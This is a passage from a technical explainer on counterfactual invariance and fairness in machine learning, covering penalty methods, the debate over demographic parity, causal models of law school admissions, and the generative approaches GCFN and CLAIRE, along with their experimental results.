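$$\mathrm{MMD}\big(P(f(X)\mid A=0),\; P(f(X)\mid A=1)\big)$$

The conditional penalty makes the same comparison separately for each label and adds the results:

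$$\sum_{y\in\{0,1\}}\mathrm{MMD}\big(P(f(X)\mid A=0,Y=y),\; P(f(X)\mid A=1,Y=y)\big)$$

The marginal penalty suits causal prediction with confounding, and the conditional penalty suits anti-causal prediction or selection. Both require data that record A or a proxy for it, such as a star rating for sentiment, but nobody has to write counterfactual reviews.

The wrong penalty can make a model worse. In the film example, the marginal penalty would apply to the invariant model because it classifies 74% of romantic-comedy reviews as favourable but only 26% of horror reviews. Training could reduce the penalty by making the model ignore praise, which would make it less accurate. It could also teach the model to recognise horror films and raise their scores, which would make it more dependent on genre.

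Even the right penalty does not guarantee invariance, because the penalty compares groups, while invariance concerns each individual text. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, give a minimal example with a yes-or-no output and a two-valued attribute. Applied to hiring, it could be a model that approves half the women and half the men. The model might approve the same people whatever their sex. But the approval rates would be the same if it approved one half of the applicants only if they were women and the other half only if they were men, so that changing anyone's sex would reverse the decision. Fawkes and Evans proved that, for a yes-or-no output, no set of independence conditions limits how often changing the attribute would change the output.

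### When an invariant model keeps its advantage

To find out when invariance helps if the association between A and Y changes, Veitch and colleagues consider shifts in which the causal graph and the overall proportions of the labels stay the same, and only the confounder's distribution or the selection rule changes. They proved that the best invariant model in the training data is then also the best invariant model after the shift, in any of three situations:

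- The label causes the text.
- The text causes the label, the association comes from selection alone, and it is purely spurious.
- The text causes the label, the association comes from confounding alone and is purely spurious, and the confounder's effect on the label simply adds to the effect of the text.

In a made-up example with equal numbers of film reviews from each genre, a review containing praise has a 90% chance of being favourable, and reversing the link between genre and rating does not change that. But if 80% of all reviews became favourable, the chance would rise to 97%, which is why the theorem holds the label proportions fixed.

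In the helpfulness example, detail adds 40 points whatever the product, so the weight a model should give it does not depend on the mix of books and shoes. If only book buyers cared about detail, the right weight would depend on the mix, and the weight a model learned from one shop's reviews could be wrong for another's.

The theorem compares invariant models only with each other. A model that uses the attribute may still predict better in every setting, because an invariant model must also ignore $X_{A\wedge Y}$. Suppose the word "hilarious" appears in all favourable reviews of comedies and nowhere else. Any review containing the word is then favourable, however common comedies are. An invariant model cannot use the word, because it would disappear from the review if the film belonged to another genre.

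Veitch and colleagues proved that this disadvantage disappears if the association is purely spurious, $X_{A\wedge Y}$ adds no information about the label, and every value of A in the data occurs with more than one label. Under those conditions, the best invariant model also has the best worst-case performance of any model across the possible shifts. A model that uses the association to predict better in one setting will predict worse in a setting where the association is reversed.

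### Experiments on Amazon reviews

Veitch and colleagues tested the penalties by training BERT on Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery. To obtain exact counterfactuals, they first invented an attribute by flipping a coin for each review and attaching one of two meaningless endings to common words such as "the", giving "thexxxxx" or "theyyyyy". The label was whether the reviewer gave a high rating, which makes this anti-causal prediction. They sampled the data so that the label matched the coin in 30% of reviews, which left 13,315 for training.

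Swapping the endings changed the predicted label in 1.4% of reviews after training with the conditional penalty, the one that matches the graph. The lowest rate with the marginal penalty was 2.8%. A strong marginal penalty could also stabilize the predicted probabilities, but only with very low accuracy.

They then used real sentiment as the attribute, with the star rating as a proxy. The label was helpfulness for causal prediction and whether the product was tagged "Clothing" for anti-causal prediction. In both training sets, the label matched the sentiment in 30% of cases. For the helpfulness task, they arranged this by requiring different numbers of votes for positive and negative reviews, so the confounding in this real text was artificial.

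The invariance test replaced positive adjectives with negative ones and vice versa. The matching penalty made predictions more stable in both tasks, while the marginal penalty made the "Clothing" model more sensitive to the adjectives than it was without a penalty. The matching penalty also helped when the association between label and sentiment changed. Without a penalty, accuracy fell steeply as the label matched the sentiment more often, and when they matched 80% of the time, the helpfulness model did worse than chance. Models with the matching penalty lost less accuracy, but they were somewhat less accurate on data like the training set.

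Another test used natural language inference, with the presence of negation words as the attribute. Crowd workers had written the sentences to fit a given label, so the label causes the text. As the theory predicts, the conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy for the worst-performing combination of label and negation, with little loss of overall accuracy, and the marginal penalty gave no improvement. But when the conditional penalty was too strong, the model gave every example the same label.

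A developer who does not know the causal graph may be able to use invariant risk minimisation instead, which trains a model on several data sets in which the association has different strengths. It penalises the model if rescaling its scores would improve the fit in any one of them, which discourages reliance on clues whose reliability varies. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on three collections of text, after inserting artificial clues through confounding, selection or direct influence of the label. When the association was reversed at test time, the method was more accurate than ordinary training in all nine combinations of collection and mechanism, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. Accuracy rose from 50.1% to 63.8% for predicting the helpfulness of book reviews with confounding, and from 20.9% to 70.1% for telling thrillers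 from romances by their plot descriptions with selection.

They concluded that the source of the association matters less than whether its strength varies between the training sets. But they trained only a single layer on top of a fixed language model and kept the label proportions equal. The method also lost 2.2 to 11.7 points on data like the training data.

The loss of accuracy is harder to avoid when the clue has a meaning of its own. In another test, the name Morgan Freeman usually appeared in positive film reviews and Adam Sandler in negative ones. The ordinary model's accuracy was 87.0% when the inserted name matched the review's sentiment and 57.4% when it did not. A strong penalty narrowed the gap, with accuracies of 72.6% and 67.1%, but accuracy on reviews without an inserted name fell from 75.9% to 71.6%.

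### What the conditions mean for group fairness

When A is a protected attribute such as race, the two independence conditions are familiar measures of group fairness. The condition $f(X) \perp A$ is demographic parity, which for a lender means approving the same share of each group. The condition $f(X) \perp A \mid Y$ is equalised odds, which means approving the same share of each group among people who would repay, and likewise among those who would not. The two usually conflict when the groups differ in how often they repay. Veitch and colleagues point out that, by their theorem, counterfactual fairness implies one or the other depending on the causal graph.

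In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) extended this to three kinds of biased data. They assume that the association is purely spurious and that nothing in the graph causes the protected attribute.

- If the labels contain errors that depend on the attribute, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity. Their example is a record of crimes in which race affects who is prosecuted but not who commits a crime.
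- If both the attribute and the label affect who enters the data, it is equivalent to equalised odds.
- If the attribute and the predictors affect who enters the data, as when a bank has records only for the customers it attracts, it is equivalent to calibration. This means that people with the same prediction have the same chance of the outcome in each group.

They also proved that, under either kind of selection, the best counterfactually fair model is the most accurate model of any kind on data without the selection. If the selection involves the label, this holds only if the label proportions also stay the same. To build such a model, they train an ordinary one on X and A, get its prediction for each possible value of A, and average those predictions. If the association is purely spurious, the averaged prediction depends only on the part of X that A does not influence.

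In a test on census income data with a simulated attribute, when the data were selected on the label, the fair model was less accurate than the ordinary one on the biased data (86.1% against 87.7%). On unbiased data it was more accurate (86.6% against 85.7%) and matched a model trained on unbiased data. When the labels contained errors, the fair model was also more accurate than the ordinary one on unbiased data (82.0% against 80.3%), but a model trained on correct labels reached 86.7%. When the data were selected on the predictors, all the models did about equally well.

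### Is counterfactual fairness just demographic parity?

*Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2022) argues that the causal definition adds little. Suppose a model's predictions depend only on hidden traits, such as knowledge, that are independent of the protected attribute. Every group then has the same distribution of predictions, so counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity.

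Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, accepts this implication only as a special case. It can fail if the attribute and the hidden traits share a cause, or if the model uses other characteristics associated with the attribute. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) likewise proves the implication for a model of university admissions without confounding. With confounding, an invariant model can still treat the groups differently, as the film model in the table does when it predicts "yes" for 74% of one group and 26% of the other.

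The main dispute is over whether demographic parity implies counterfactual fairness. Rosenblatt and Witter take any predictor that satisfies demographic parity, treat its output as an estimate of a hidden trait, and define a new predictor that returns that trait. Since the trait does not change with the attribute, the new predictor counts as counterfactually fair. Silva objects that calling a number a hidden trait does not make it a cause of anything, or show what would have happened to a real person if the attribute had been different.

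Silva's counterexample uses a bell curve for each of two groups. Applied to exam marks, it gives a predictor that reports how far a student's mark X lies above the group's average, in standard deviations:

$$\hat{Y} = \frac{X - \mu_A}{\sigma_A}$$

The predictions have the same distribution in both groups, so demographic parity holds. For a student one standard deviation above average, counterfactual fairness requires that she would also have been one standard deviation above average as a member of the other group. If ρ is the correlation between the marks a student would get as a member of each group, her counterfactual prediction has mean ρ and variance 1 − ρ², so it is certain to equal her actual prediction only if ρ = 1. ρ cannot be estimated from data, because no student sits the exam as a member of both groups.

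Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledged that demographic parity need not imply counterfactual fairness under a given causal model. Their result applies when the analyst is free to choose the model. But an analyst who chooses it to fit the predictor can call almost anything fair, so Silva's objection is stronger. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) still presents the equivalence of demographic parity and counterfactual fairness as an established result.

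The counterexample also shows a weakness in the equivalences of Anthis and Veitch, which assume that causal effects never cancel exactly. Silva's predictor subtracts the group average in order to cancel the effect of A on the mark. Training with a parity penalty could produce the same kind of cancellation, so the assumption is least safe for models trained this way.

Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, found a version of the equivalence that is compatible with Silva's reply. They assume that a student's ability is independent of gender and can be worked out from gender and school record. To compute a counterfactual, they keep the ability fixed and redraw all other influences, such as a distracting neighbour during homework. Counterfactual fairness then means demographic parity among students of equal ability. This is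 stricter than overall parity, which a predictor could achieve by favouring able women and weak men. Redrawing the other influences avoids the unknown correlation ρ, but it assumes that only ability would stay the same if the student's gender were different.

### The sarcastic reviewer

Training on counterfactual versions avoids the gap between groups and individuals, because the model sees the same text with different values of the attribute. It works only if the generator produces all the versions that the causal model allows. The sarcastic reviewer of Mouli and colleagues, who writes in a positive tone about a product he dislikes, shows how an editor can miss one. The task is again to predict helpfulness while ignoring sentiment, and half of all reviewers like the product:

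| Type of writer | Share of writers | Likes the product | Dislikes the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straightforward | 90% | Positive tone | Negative tone |
| Sarcastic | 10% | Neutral tone | Positive tone |

Straightforward writers who like the product write 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% of all reviews, and sarcastic writers who dislike it write 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%. Both groups write positive reviews, so 10% of positive reviews are sarcastic. Reversing the writer's opinion makes a sarcastic positive review neutral and a straightforward one negative. An invariant model must therefore treat the positive, negative and neutral versions of a review alike when they contain the same information.

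An editor (a person, a program or a trained model) that considers only the most likely explanation never writes that neutral version. Mouli and colleagues call such an editor a context-guessing machine.

The omission matters most if the training data contain few neutral reviews. In this example, only a sarcastic writer who likes the product writes neutral reviews, so an editor who saw one would correctly write a positive version and supply the missing link. Mouli and colleagues' proof therefore uses a numerical example in which guessing fails even if the data contain every possible input. Let X = A + 2U, where A is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and U is −1, 0 or 1 with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. X can be −3, −1, 1 or 3.

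If X = 1, either A = −1 and U = 1, or A = 1 and U = 0. The first explanation is twice as likely, so the guesser uses it, changes A to 1 and generates X = 3. In the same way, it pairs −1 with −3. It never generates the counterfactuals for U = 0, where changing A turns 1 into −1. The model learns to treat 1 like 3 and −1 like −3, but it can still treat the two pairs differently.

If the editor instead samples explanations according to their probability, it will assume that the writer was sarcastic in one in ten edits of a positive review, and produce a neutral version. It also works for the editor to cover all the likely explanations. With human editors, a developer can state the assumed opinion in the instructions so they don't have to guess.

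In the numerical example, covering every explanation links all four values of X, so an invariant model must give them all the same output and cannot use X to predict anything. Fawkes and Evans proved that in almost all causal models where every variable is discrete and influenced by the attribute, only a constant prediction is invariant. In the review task, however, the information about the product does not depend on the writer's opinion, so an invariant model can still use it to predict helpfulness.

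## Law school admissions: counterfactual applicants from a causal model

To change an applicant's race in a table of grades, a developer needs equations that link race to the other columns, because a program can't pick out the part of a grade that depends on race the way it can find gendered words in a sentence. Kusner and colleagues wrote such equations for a Law School Admission Council survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. The survey records each student's race, sex, grade-point average before law school (GPA), entrance exam score (LSAT) and average grade in the first year of law school (FYA). The task is to predict FYA, as a school might when choosing applicants, without letting race or sex influence the prediction.

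### The equations

The simplest approach, which Kusner and colleagues call Level 1, uses only observed features that race and sex do not affect. Here there are none, because they believe that social factors bias GPA, LSAT and FYA alike. Their Level 2 model therefore adds a hidden variable, the student's knowledge K, which is independent of race R and sex S:

$$K \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

$$\text{GPA} \sim \mathcal{N}(b_1 + k_1 K + r_1 R + s_1 S,\; \sigma)$$

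$$\text{LSAT} \sim \text{Poisson}\big(e^{\,b_2 + k_2 K + r_2 R + s_2 S}\big)$$

$$\text{FYA} \sim \mathcal{N}(k_3 K + r_3 R + s_3 S,\; 1)$$

Here 𝒩 is a bell curve with a given mean and standard deviation, and the Poisson distribution produces whole numbers with a given mean. The weights k, r and s set how strongly knowledge, race and sex affect each grade, and b₁ and b₂ set the starting levels. The model controversially treats race as a cause that an analyst can set to another value.

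The Level 3 model has no knowledge variable. It gives each grade its own error term, which is independent of race and sex:

$$\text{GPA} = b_1 + r_1 R + s_1 S + \epsilon_1$$

LSAT and FYA have equations of the same form. The error terms may be correlated, because a student who does better than expected in one exam often does so in another.

Kusner and colleagues built a fair predictor from each model. For Level 2, they estimated each student's knowledge from the data and trained a predictor, Fair K, on the estimates. For Level 3, they predicted GPA and LSAT from race and sex, then trained a predictor, Fair Add, on the differences between the actual and predicted values.

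### One applicant's counterfactual

In a made-up example that ignores sex, applicants with R = 0 have an average GPA of 3.3 and an average LSAT of 37, while those with R = 1 average 2.9 and 29. An applicant with R = 1 has a GPA of 3.2 and an LSAT of 33. Level 3 gives an exact counterfactual:

1. Abduction: the error terms are 3.2 − 2.9 = 0.3 for GPA and 33 − 29 = 4 for LSAT.
2. Action: set R = 0.
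3. Prediction: GPA becomes 3.3 + 0.3 = 3.6 and LSAT becomes 37 + 4 = 41.

Fair Add uses only the error terms, 0.3 and 4, so it gives both versions the same prediction. An applicant with R = 0 and the same grades, 3.2 and 33, has error terms of −0.1 and −4 and gets a lower prediction.

Under Level 2, the grades are only evidence about knowledge. Suppose one unit of K adds 0.2 to GPA and about 10% to the expected LSAT, and that GPA varies around its expected value with a standard deviation of 0.3. By Bayes' rule, this applicant's knowledge is then about 0.6, with a standard deviation of about 0.75. Setting R = 0 gives an expected GPA of 3.42 and an expected LSAT of about 39. These are lower than the Level 3 values because Level 2 treats more than half of the applicant's lead over the group average as random variation and resamples it.

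Redrawing it changes the record even when the developer leaves R at 1. The expected GPA is 3.02 instead of 3.2 and the expected LSAT score is 31 instead of 33, so the generator fails the composition test. Kusner and colleagues avoid an unfair comparison by generating both the original and counterfactual versions from the model.

The label changes too, because the equation for FYA contains race. Copying the original label onto the new record, as the word-swapping methods do, would be wrong under this model. The penalty on the difference between two predictions is the better choice here because it doesn't use a label.

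### What fairness cost in accuracy

Kusner and colleagues compared four predictors by their root mean squared error (RMSE), which measures the typical size of a prediction error. The RMSE was 0.873 for a model that used every feature, 0.894 for one that left out race and sex, 0.929 for Fair K and 0.918 for Fair Add. Fair Add was more accurate than Fair K but relies on stronger assumptions.

Including race as an input did not make the full model fair, because race affects FYA and a model that predicts FYA as well as possible reproduces that effect. It worked for the insurer in the red-car example because race had no effect on accidents.

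To measure unfairness, they used the Level 2 model to generate students with their actual and counterfactual attributes, then compared the predictions for the two versions. Changing race shifted the full model's predictions and, somewhat less, those of the model without race and sex. Changing sex made little difference because the fitted weights for men and women were close for GPA (0.93 and 1.06) and equal for LSAT.

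This audit assumes that Level 2 is true, so it cannot reveal errors in Level 2. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that such equations generally cannot be tested, even with experiments on every variable, and advise treating them as provisional.

### Learning the equations with neural networks

A developer can fit the equations without choosing their form in advance. *FairPFN* (2024) keeps a causal graph for the law school data but fits the relationships with random forests, which combine many decision trees and can capture non-linear effects. It then infers the noise terms for GPA and LSAT.

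Neural networks can also learn the hidden variable. Grari, Lamprier and Detyniecki (2020), in *Adversarial Learning for Counterfactual Fairness*, describe the usual design, a variational autoencoder, which generates a counterfactual in three steps:

1. An encoder turns the record x, the label y and the attribute a into a code u, a short list of numbers that plays the part of knowledge.
2. The developer replaces a with a new value a′.
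3. A decoder turns u and a′ into a new record.

The encoder produces a distribution q of possible codes and draws one from it. Training minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{u\sim q(u\mid x,y,a)}\big[\log p(x,y\mid u,a)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(u\mid x,y,a)\,\|\,p(u)\big)$$

The first term is large when the decoder reconstructs the original record badly. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the distribution of the code is from a standard normal distribution p(u). It penalizes storing information in the code that does not improve the reconstruction. The decoder receives the attribute separately, so in theory the code does not need to contain it.

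### How the attribute leaks into the code

In practice, the code often retains part of the attribute. Suppose exam scores average 50 in group 0 and 60 in group 1. The encoder converts a score x from group a into the code u = x − 10ca, where c is learned, and the decoder adds 10ca back. The decoder reproduces every score perfectly for any value of c, but changing the group from 0 to 1 raises a score by 10c points. If c = 1, the codes have the same average in both groups and the score rises by the full 10 points. If c = 0, the code is the score itself, and changing the group leaves the score unchanged. A penalty on the original and counterfactual pair then compares a record with itself, so it cannot discourage the model from using the difference between the groups.

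Leakage can also occur with hand-written equations. The Level 3 method subtracts only the group average. If the standard deviation were 10 in one group and 5 in the other, a score 15 points above average would be fairly common in the first group and very rare in the second, so the error term would still reveal the group. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) shows a similar problem with a hidden variable like the one Kusner and colleagues use. When the equations omitted a non-linear effect, the fitted hidden variable absorbed it and became dependent on the attribute, despite the model's assumption that they were independent.

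One remedy is to add a penalty when the codes differ between groups. The method mCEVAE, by Pfohl and colleagues, uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the distance between distributions that Veitch and colleagues used for their penalties. It compares each group's codes with the standard bell curve:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\mathrm{MMD}\big(q(u\mid A=a_k),\; p(u)\big)$$

where m is the number of groups. Another version compares the groups' codes with each other.

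Grari and colleagues use an adversary instead, a second network that tries to guess the attribute from the code. The adversary learns to increase the following term, while the encoder learns to reduce it:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\psi(a\mid u)\big]$$

Here p_ψ(a | u) is the probability the adversary assigns to the true attribute, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the adversary can do no better than guess from the groups' overall proportions, the code u no longer helps it predict the attribute.

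The comparison of the methods used census data, with gender as the sensitive attribute. The table shows how strongly the codes depended on gender, measured by a correlation coefficient that also detects non-linear relationships. The coefficient is 0 for independence and 1 for complete dependence.

| Penalty on the code | Encoder sees record and label | Encoder also sees gender |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 0.70 |
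| MMD to the bell curve | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| MMD between groups | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Adversary | 0.18 | 0.55 |

The adversary did best in both columns, though it was far from perfect when the encoder saw gender. When the encoder saw the record and gender without the label, however, matching the bell curve reduced the dependence to 0.36, compared with 0.53 for the adversary.

To see how leakage affects a trained predictor, they simulated car-insurance customers, with age as the sensitive attribute, so that they knew the true counterfactuals. The ordinary model had an unfairness score of about 0.18, based on the squared difference between its predictions for true counterfactual pairs. Training with the pair penalty reduced this score only to 0.133 when the pairs came from an autoencoder without a penalty on the code, and to 0.156 with MMD. With the adversary, the score fell to 0.0014 and accuracy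 fell from 99.5% to 93.2%. Some loss of accuracy was inevitable because age directly affects the cost of insurance in this simulation.

The adversary also has an advantage over MMD for attributes such as age, because it can predict a number, whereas MMD needs enough people at each value to compare distributions. The developer must still decide which ages to generate. Grari and colleagues advise against drawing them from the training data, because the predictor would rarely be trained on counterfactuals with unusual ages. They either draw all values with equal probability or train another network to find the values that change each person's prediction most. On data about crime in US communities, where the attribute was an ethnic group's share of the population, drawing values with equal probability reduced the average squared change in the prediction from 0.741 to 0.015, and using the network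 reduced it to 0.008.

Leakage can also distort a measure of fairness that relies on the hidden variable. Generali Lince and colleagues used the Level 2 model to estimate law students' knowledge, then adjusted a regression's predictions so that Black and white students with equal knowledge would get similar ones. The adjusted predictions had an RMSE of 1.054, compared with 1.086 for Fair K. Their remaining unfairness was 0.009, compared with 0.088 for a method of similar accuracy. Generali Lince and colleagues warn that bias may persist if the estimated knowledge still depends on race.

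### Two counterfactuals that fit the same data

Even a code that is independent of the attribute does not determine the counterfactual. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 in group 0 and 60 in group 1, and a standard deviation of 10 in both. An applicant from group 0 scores 65, which is 1.5 standard deviations above the group's mean.

If people who do well in one group would also do well in the other, the map from actual to counterfactual scores is increasing, and the applicant would have scored 60 + 15 = 75 in group 1. If the map is decreasing, the applicant would have scored 60 − 15 = 45. In terms of F₀ and F₁, which give the share of each group that scores at or below a given value, the two maps are

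$$x' = F_1^{-1}\big(F_0(x)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad x' = F_1^{-1}\big(1-F_0(x)\big)$$

Both maps give group 0's scores exactly the same distribution as group 1's, so the counterfactual is non-identifiable, meaning that no amount of data can determine which map is right. In an autoencoder, the increasing map corresponds to the codes (x − 50)/10 for group 0 and (x − 60)/10 for group 1. Reversing the sign of group 1's codes gives the decreasing map. With either map, the codes have the same distribution in both groups, so an adversary can't use them to predict the group, and the decoder can still reconstruct every score. Both maps also pass the tests of effectiveness, composition and reversibility.

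If the generator learned the wrong map, the penalty would train the model to treat a score of 65 like one of 45, and so to ignore whether an applicant did well.

The two maps are extreme cases of Silva's exam example, in which ρ is the correlation between the marks a student would get as a member of each group. The increasing map corresponds to ρ = 1 and the decreasing map to ρ = −1. If ρ were 0.5, the counterfactual score would be uncertain, with a mean of 67.5.

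Choosing the increasing map requires an assumption, such as that knowledge raises scores in every group. Kusner and colleagues' equations include this assumption because they give knowledge the same weight for every race. A neural decoder that receives the group as an input can violate it, since the same change in the code can raise scores in one group and lower them in another. Optimal transport pairs members of two groups to minimise the total distance between partners, which produces the increasing map when there is one score. *FlipTest* (2019) used optimal transport on the law school data and compared the results with the causal model's counterfactuals.

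With several scores, infinitely many maps are possible. Suppose GPA and LSAT are uncorrelated within each group and follow bell curves. A map could turn an applicant with an average GPA and an outstanding LSAT into one with an outstanding GPA and an average LSAT. If it swapped every applicant's relative standing on the two scores in this way, the group's distribution would stay the same.

### GCFN: training against the worst of several generators

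In *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness*, Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues (2023) try to handle this ambiguity with a system called GCFN. They divide the features into covariates X, which the attribute does not affect, and mediators M, which it may affect. For law students, GPA and LSAT are mediators. The developer does not need to know how the mediators affect one another.

GCFN uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator and a discriminator train against each other:

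1. The generator takes an applicant's covariates, attribute and mediators, and produces one version of the mediators for each group.
2. The program replaces the version for the applicant's own group with the real mediators.
3. The discriminator sees the covariates and both versions, and guesses which version is real.
4. The generator learns to make the discriminator guess wrong.

The objective is

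$$\min_G\max_D\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log D(X,\tilde G)_A\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert M-G(X,A,M)_A\rVert^2\big]$$

G̃ is the pair after the replacement, and D(X, G̃)_A is the probability that the discriminator assigns to the real version. The second term, with weight α, trains the generator to reproduce the real mediators for the applicant's own group.

This design has no code through which the attribute could leak. A generator that copied the mediators would also fail, because its scores for group 1 would average 50 while the real scores average 60, and the discriminator would learn to tell them apart.

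In the second stage, GCFN trains a predictor h with a pair penalty. Since a GAN may learn either map, Ma and colleagues train ten and use the one that gives the largest penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary}}(h) + \lambda\max_{j=1,\dots,10}\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(h(X,M)-h(X,\hat M^{(j)}_{A'})\big)^2\Big]$$

Here M̂^{(j)}_{A′} is the counterfactual version from generator j. If one generator turns 65 into 75 and another turns it into 45, the model has to keep its predictions similar for both.

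Ma and colleagues prove that, with enough data and successful training, a GAN finds one of the two maps, and that one of the two is the true one. The proof requires three main conditions:

- There is no hidden confounding, which means that nothing outside X affects both the attribute and the mediator.
- There is overlap, so that applicants with any given covariates occur in both groups.
- There is only one mediator, and it either always rises or always falls as a single noise term increases.

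They also show that a low penalty implies a fair predictor, as long as the penalty covers every generator that fits the data. Ten GANs may not meet this condition. The map a GAN learns depends on its random starting point and the training procedure, so all ten could learn the same one. With two mediators, such as GPA and LSAT, infinitely many maps fit the data, so ten generators cannot cover them all.

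The law school experiment with GCFN used real data on residency and race but simulated GPA, LSAT and the outcome, so the true counterfactuals were known. Gender was the sensitive attribute. GCFN's counterfactuals had an error of 0.05 in one simulation and 0.08 in the other, compared with 1 for leaving the mediators unchanged. Its combined score for accuracy and fairness was up to about 30% higher than those of the earlier methods, which included mCEVAE and the adversary of Grari and colleagues.

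But this was an easy test of the worst-case penalty, because the simulated GPA and LSAT had very little random noise. Ma and colleagues prove that the average distance between the two maps is at most twice the mediator's standard deviation among people with the same covariates and attribute. So here the two maps nearly coincide, and it hardly matters which one a GAN learns. In the exam example, by contrast, the average distance is about 16 points.

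They also applied GCFN to data on criminal defendants in Florida and compared its predictions of reoffending with those of COMPAS, a commercial risk score. GCFN wrongly classed 35.2% of Black defendants as likely to reoffend, compared with 42.0% for COMPAS. Overall accuracy rose from 66.4% with COMPAS to 67.5% with GCFN, but the rate of missed reoffenders also rose, from 26.9% to 30.3%. These group error rates do not show whether a defendant would have received the same prediction if they had been of another race.

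GCFN does not give the attribute to the predictor, on the grounds that this could only make predictions less fair. The red-car insurer is a counterexample because it needed to know race to predict fairly, and the exam scores are another. Under the increasing map, a fair predictor given only the score must make the same prediction for 65 as for 75, and for 75 as for 85, so its predictions cannot rise with the score. A predictor that is also given the group can use the applicant's distance from the group average.

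### CLAIRE: working without a given graph

A developer who does not know which features the attribute affects may assume the wrong graph. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data*, illustrate the danger with an example in which race affects education, education affects salary, and salary affects the type of car a person buys. The task is to predict salary, and the analyst wrongly believes that the car affects salary and that race does not affect the car. Suppose that changing race raises both education and the car variable by one unit, and the predictor is

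$$\hat Y = W_1\cdot\text{education} + W_2\cdot\text{car} + W_A\cdot\text{race}$$

The true effect of race on the prediction is W₁ + W₂ + W_A, but the analyst's graph gives W₁ + W_A. With weights of W₁ = 1 for education, W₂ = 0.5 for the car and W_A = −1 for race, the analyst measures no unfairness, but changing race changes the prediction by 0.5.

CLAIRE replaces the graph with two assumptions. The first is that nothing else in the data causes the sensitive attribute. The second is that the label has the same relationship with its direct causes in every group, though its relationship with other features may vary.

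An autoencoder first encodes the record and the label without the attribute, using either MMD or an adversary to remove any remaining information about the attribute. It then decodes 20 sampled codes with each new value of the attribute and combines the results for that value into one counterfactual record, for example by averaging. CLAIRE learns a ten-number summary of each record and penalises differences between the summaries of the original and its counterfactuals. It also uses invariant risk minimisation to discourage reliance on features whose relationship with the label varies across groups.

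Averaging discards some of the uncertainty that Mouli and colleagues wanted generators to preserve. If half of the plausible counterfactual scores are 45 and half are 75, the average is 60, which is not one of the plausible scores.

The researchers tested CLAIRE on 20,412 white, Black and Asian students from the law school data. The last column of the table shows the distance between the distributions of predictions when race is set to different values, so a lower number means fairer predictions.

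| Predictor | RMSE | Distance between predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Same prediction for everyone | 0.952 | 0 |
| All features | 0.896 | 65.7 |
| All features except race | 0.909 | 10.1 |
| Knowledge from the Level 2 model | 0.932 | 0.019 |
| CLAIRE with MMD | 0.909 | 0.019 |
| CLAIRE with an adversary | 0.910 | 0.018 |

Using all the features reduces the error by only 0.056 compared with giving everyone the same prediction (first row). The predictor based on knowledge achieves just over a third of that reduction. Making the predictor fair therefore loses most of the accuracy that the grades could add, although the loss looks small.

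CLAIRE appears to avoid the loss, but the comparison has weaknesses. The competing predictors are linear regressions, so some of CLAIRE's advantage may come from a more flexible model. The fairness measure relies on the Level 2 model being true, and that model violates CLAIRE's second assumption if race affects first-year grades directly. The measure also compares whole distributions, which can match even when individual predictions change.

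In a simulation with a known graph, giving the knowledge-based method a wrong graph reduced its RMSE from 1.34 to 1.30 but increased the distance between predictions from 3.07 to 3.79. With the wrong graph, the method used a feature that the label causes, which made its predictions more accurate but less fair. CLAIRE with an adversary had an RMSE of 1.31 and a distance of 2.58.

Another way to change the model is to replace the direct link between the attribute and the label with a path through an auxiliary variable. If a developer then tests the predictor on counterfactuals from an autoencoder like CLAIRE's, the result again depends on how much of the attribute leaks into the autoencoder's latent code.

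### Letting some effects of the attribute count

Counterfactual fairness removes every effect of the attribute, including effects that a school may consider legitimate. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* uses admissions data from the University of California, Berkeley, in which 45.5% of male applicants were admitted but only 30.4% of female applicants were. The difference arose because women applied more often to departments with low admission rates. A full counterfactual would change a woman's department to the one she would have chosen as a man. If the university regards her choice of department as freely made, the counterfactual should keep her actual department.

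Path-specific counterfactual fairness requires a prediction to stay the same when the attribute changes only along the paths in the causal graph that the developer considers unfair. Suppose the law school decides that race's effect on LSAT is unfair, because it reflects unequal access to coaching, but that its effect on GPA is fair, because it reflects the choice of harder courses. The applicant with a GPA of 3.2 and an LSAT of 33 then keeps the same GPA but gets a corrected LSAT of 41, whereas the full Level 3 counterfactual changed both, to 3.6 and 41. If a scholarship depended on the LSAT, the developer would have to recompute the scholarship too.

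To make a prediction, the method infers the noise terms from the applicant's real record, sets the sensitive attribute to a fixed baseline value along the unfair paths, and recomputes the affected features. This keeps the individual information in a person's score. An earlier method by Nabi and Shpitser instead averages over all features on the unfair paths, so an applicant's own LSAT score would not affect the prediction. For complex data, the path-specific method uses autoencoder-style networks with an MMD penalty that discourages the latent code from containing information about the sensitive attribute, since that information would carry the unfair effect into the corrected features.

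Someone still has to decide which paths are fair, because we can't determine that from the data. Kusner and colleagues, who describe a similar definition, note that accepting the Berkeley result means treating the choice of department as the applicant's own, whatever cultural pressures influenced it. Similarly, a law school that attributes the gap in GPA to course choices would leave the applicant's 3.2 unchanged, while one that attributes it to underfunded schools would correct it to 3.6.

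## Object recognition: images with shape, texture and background drawn separately

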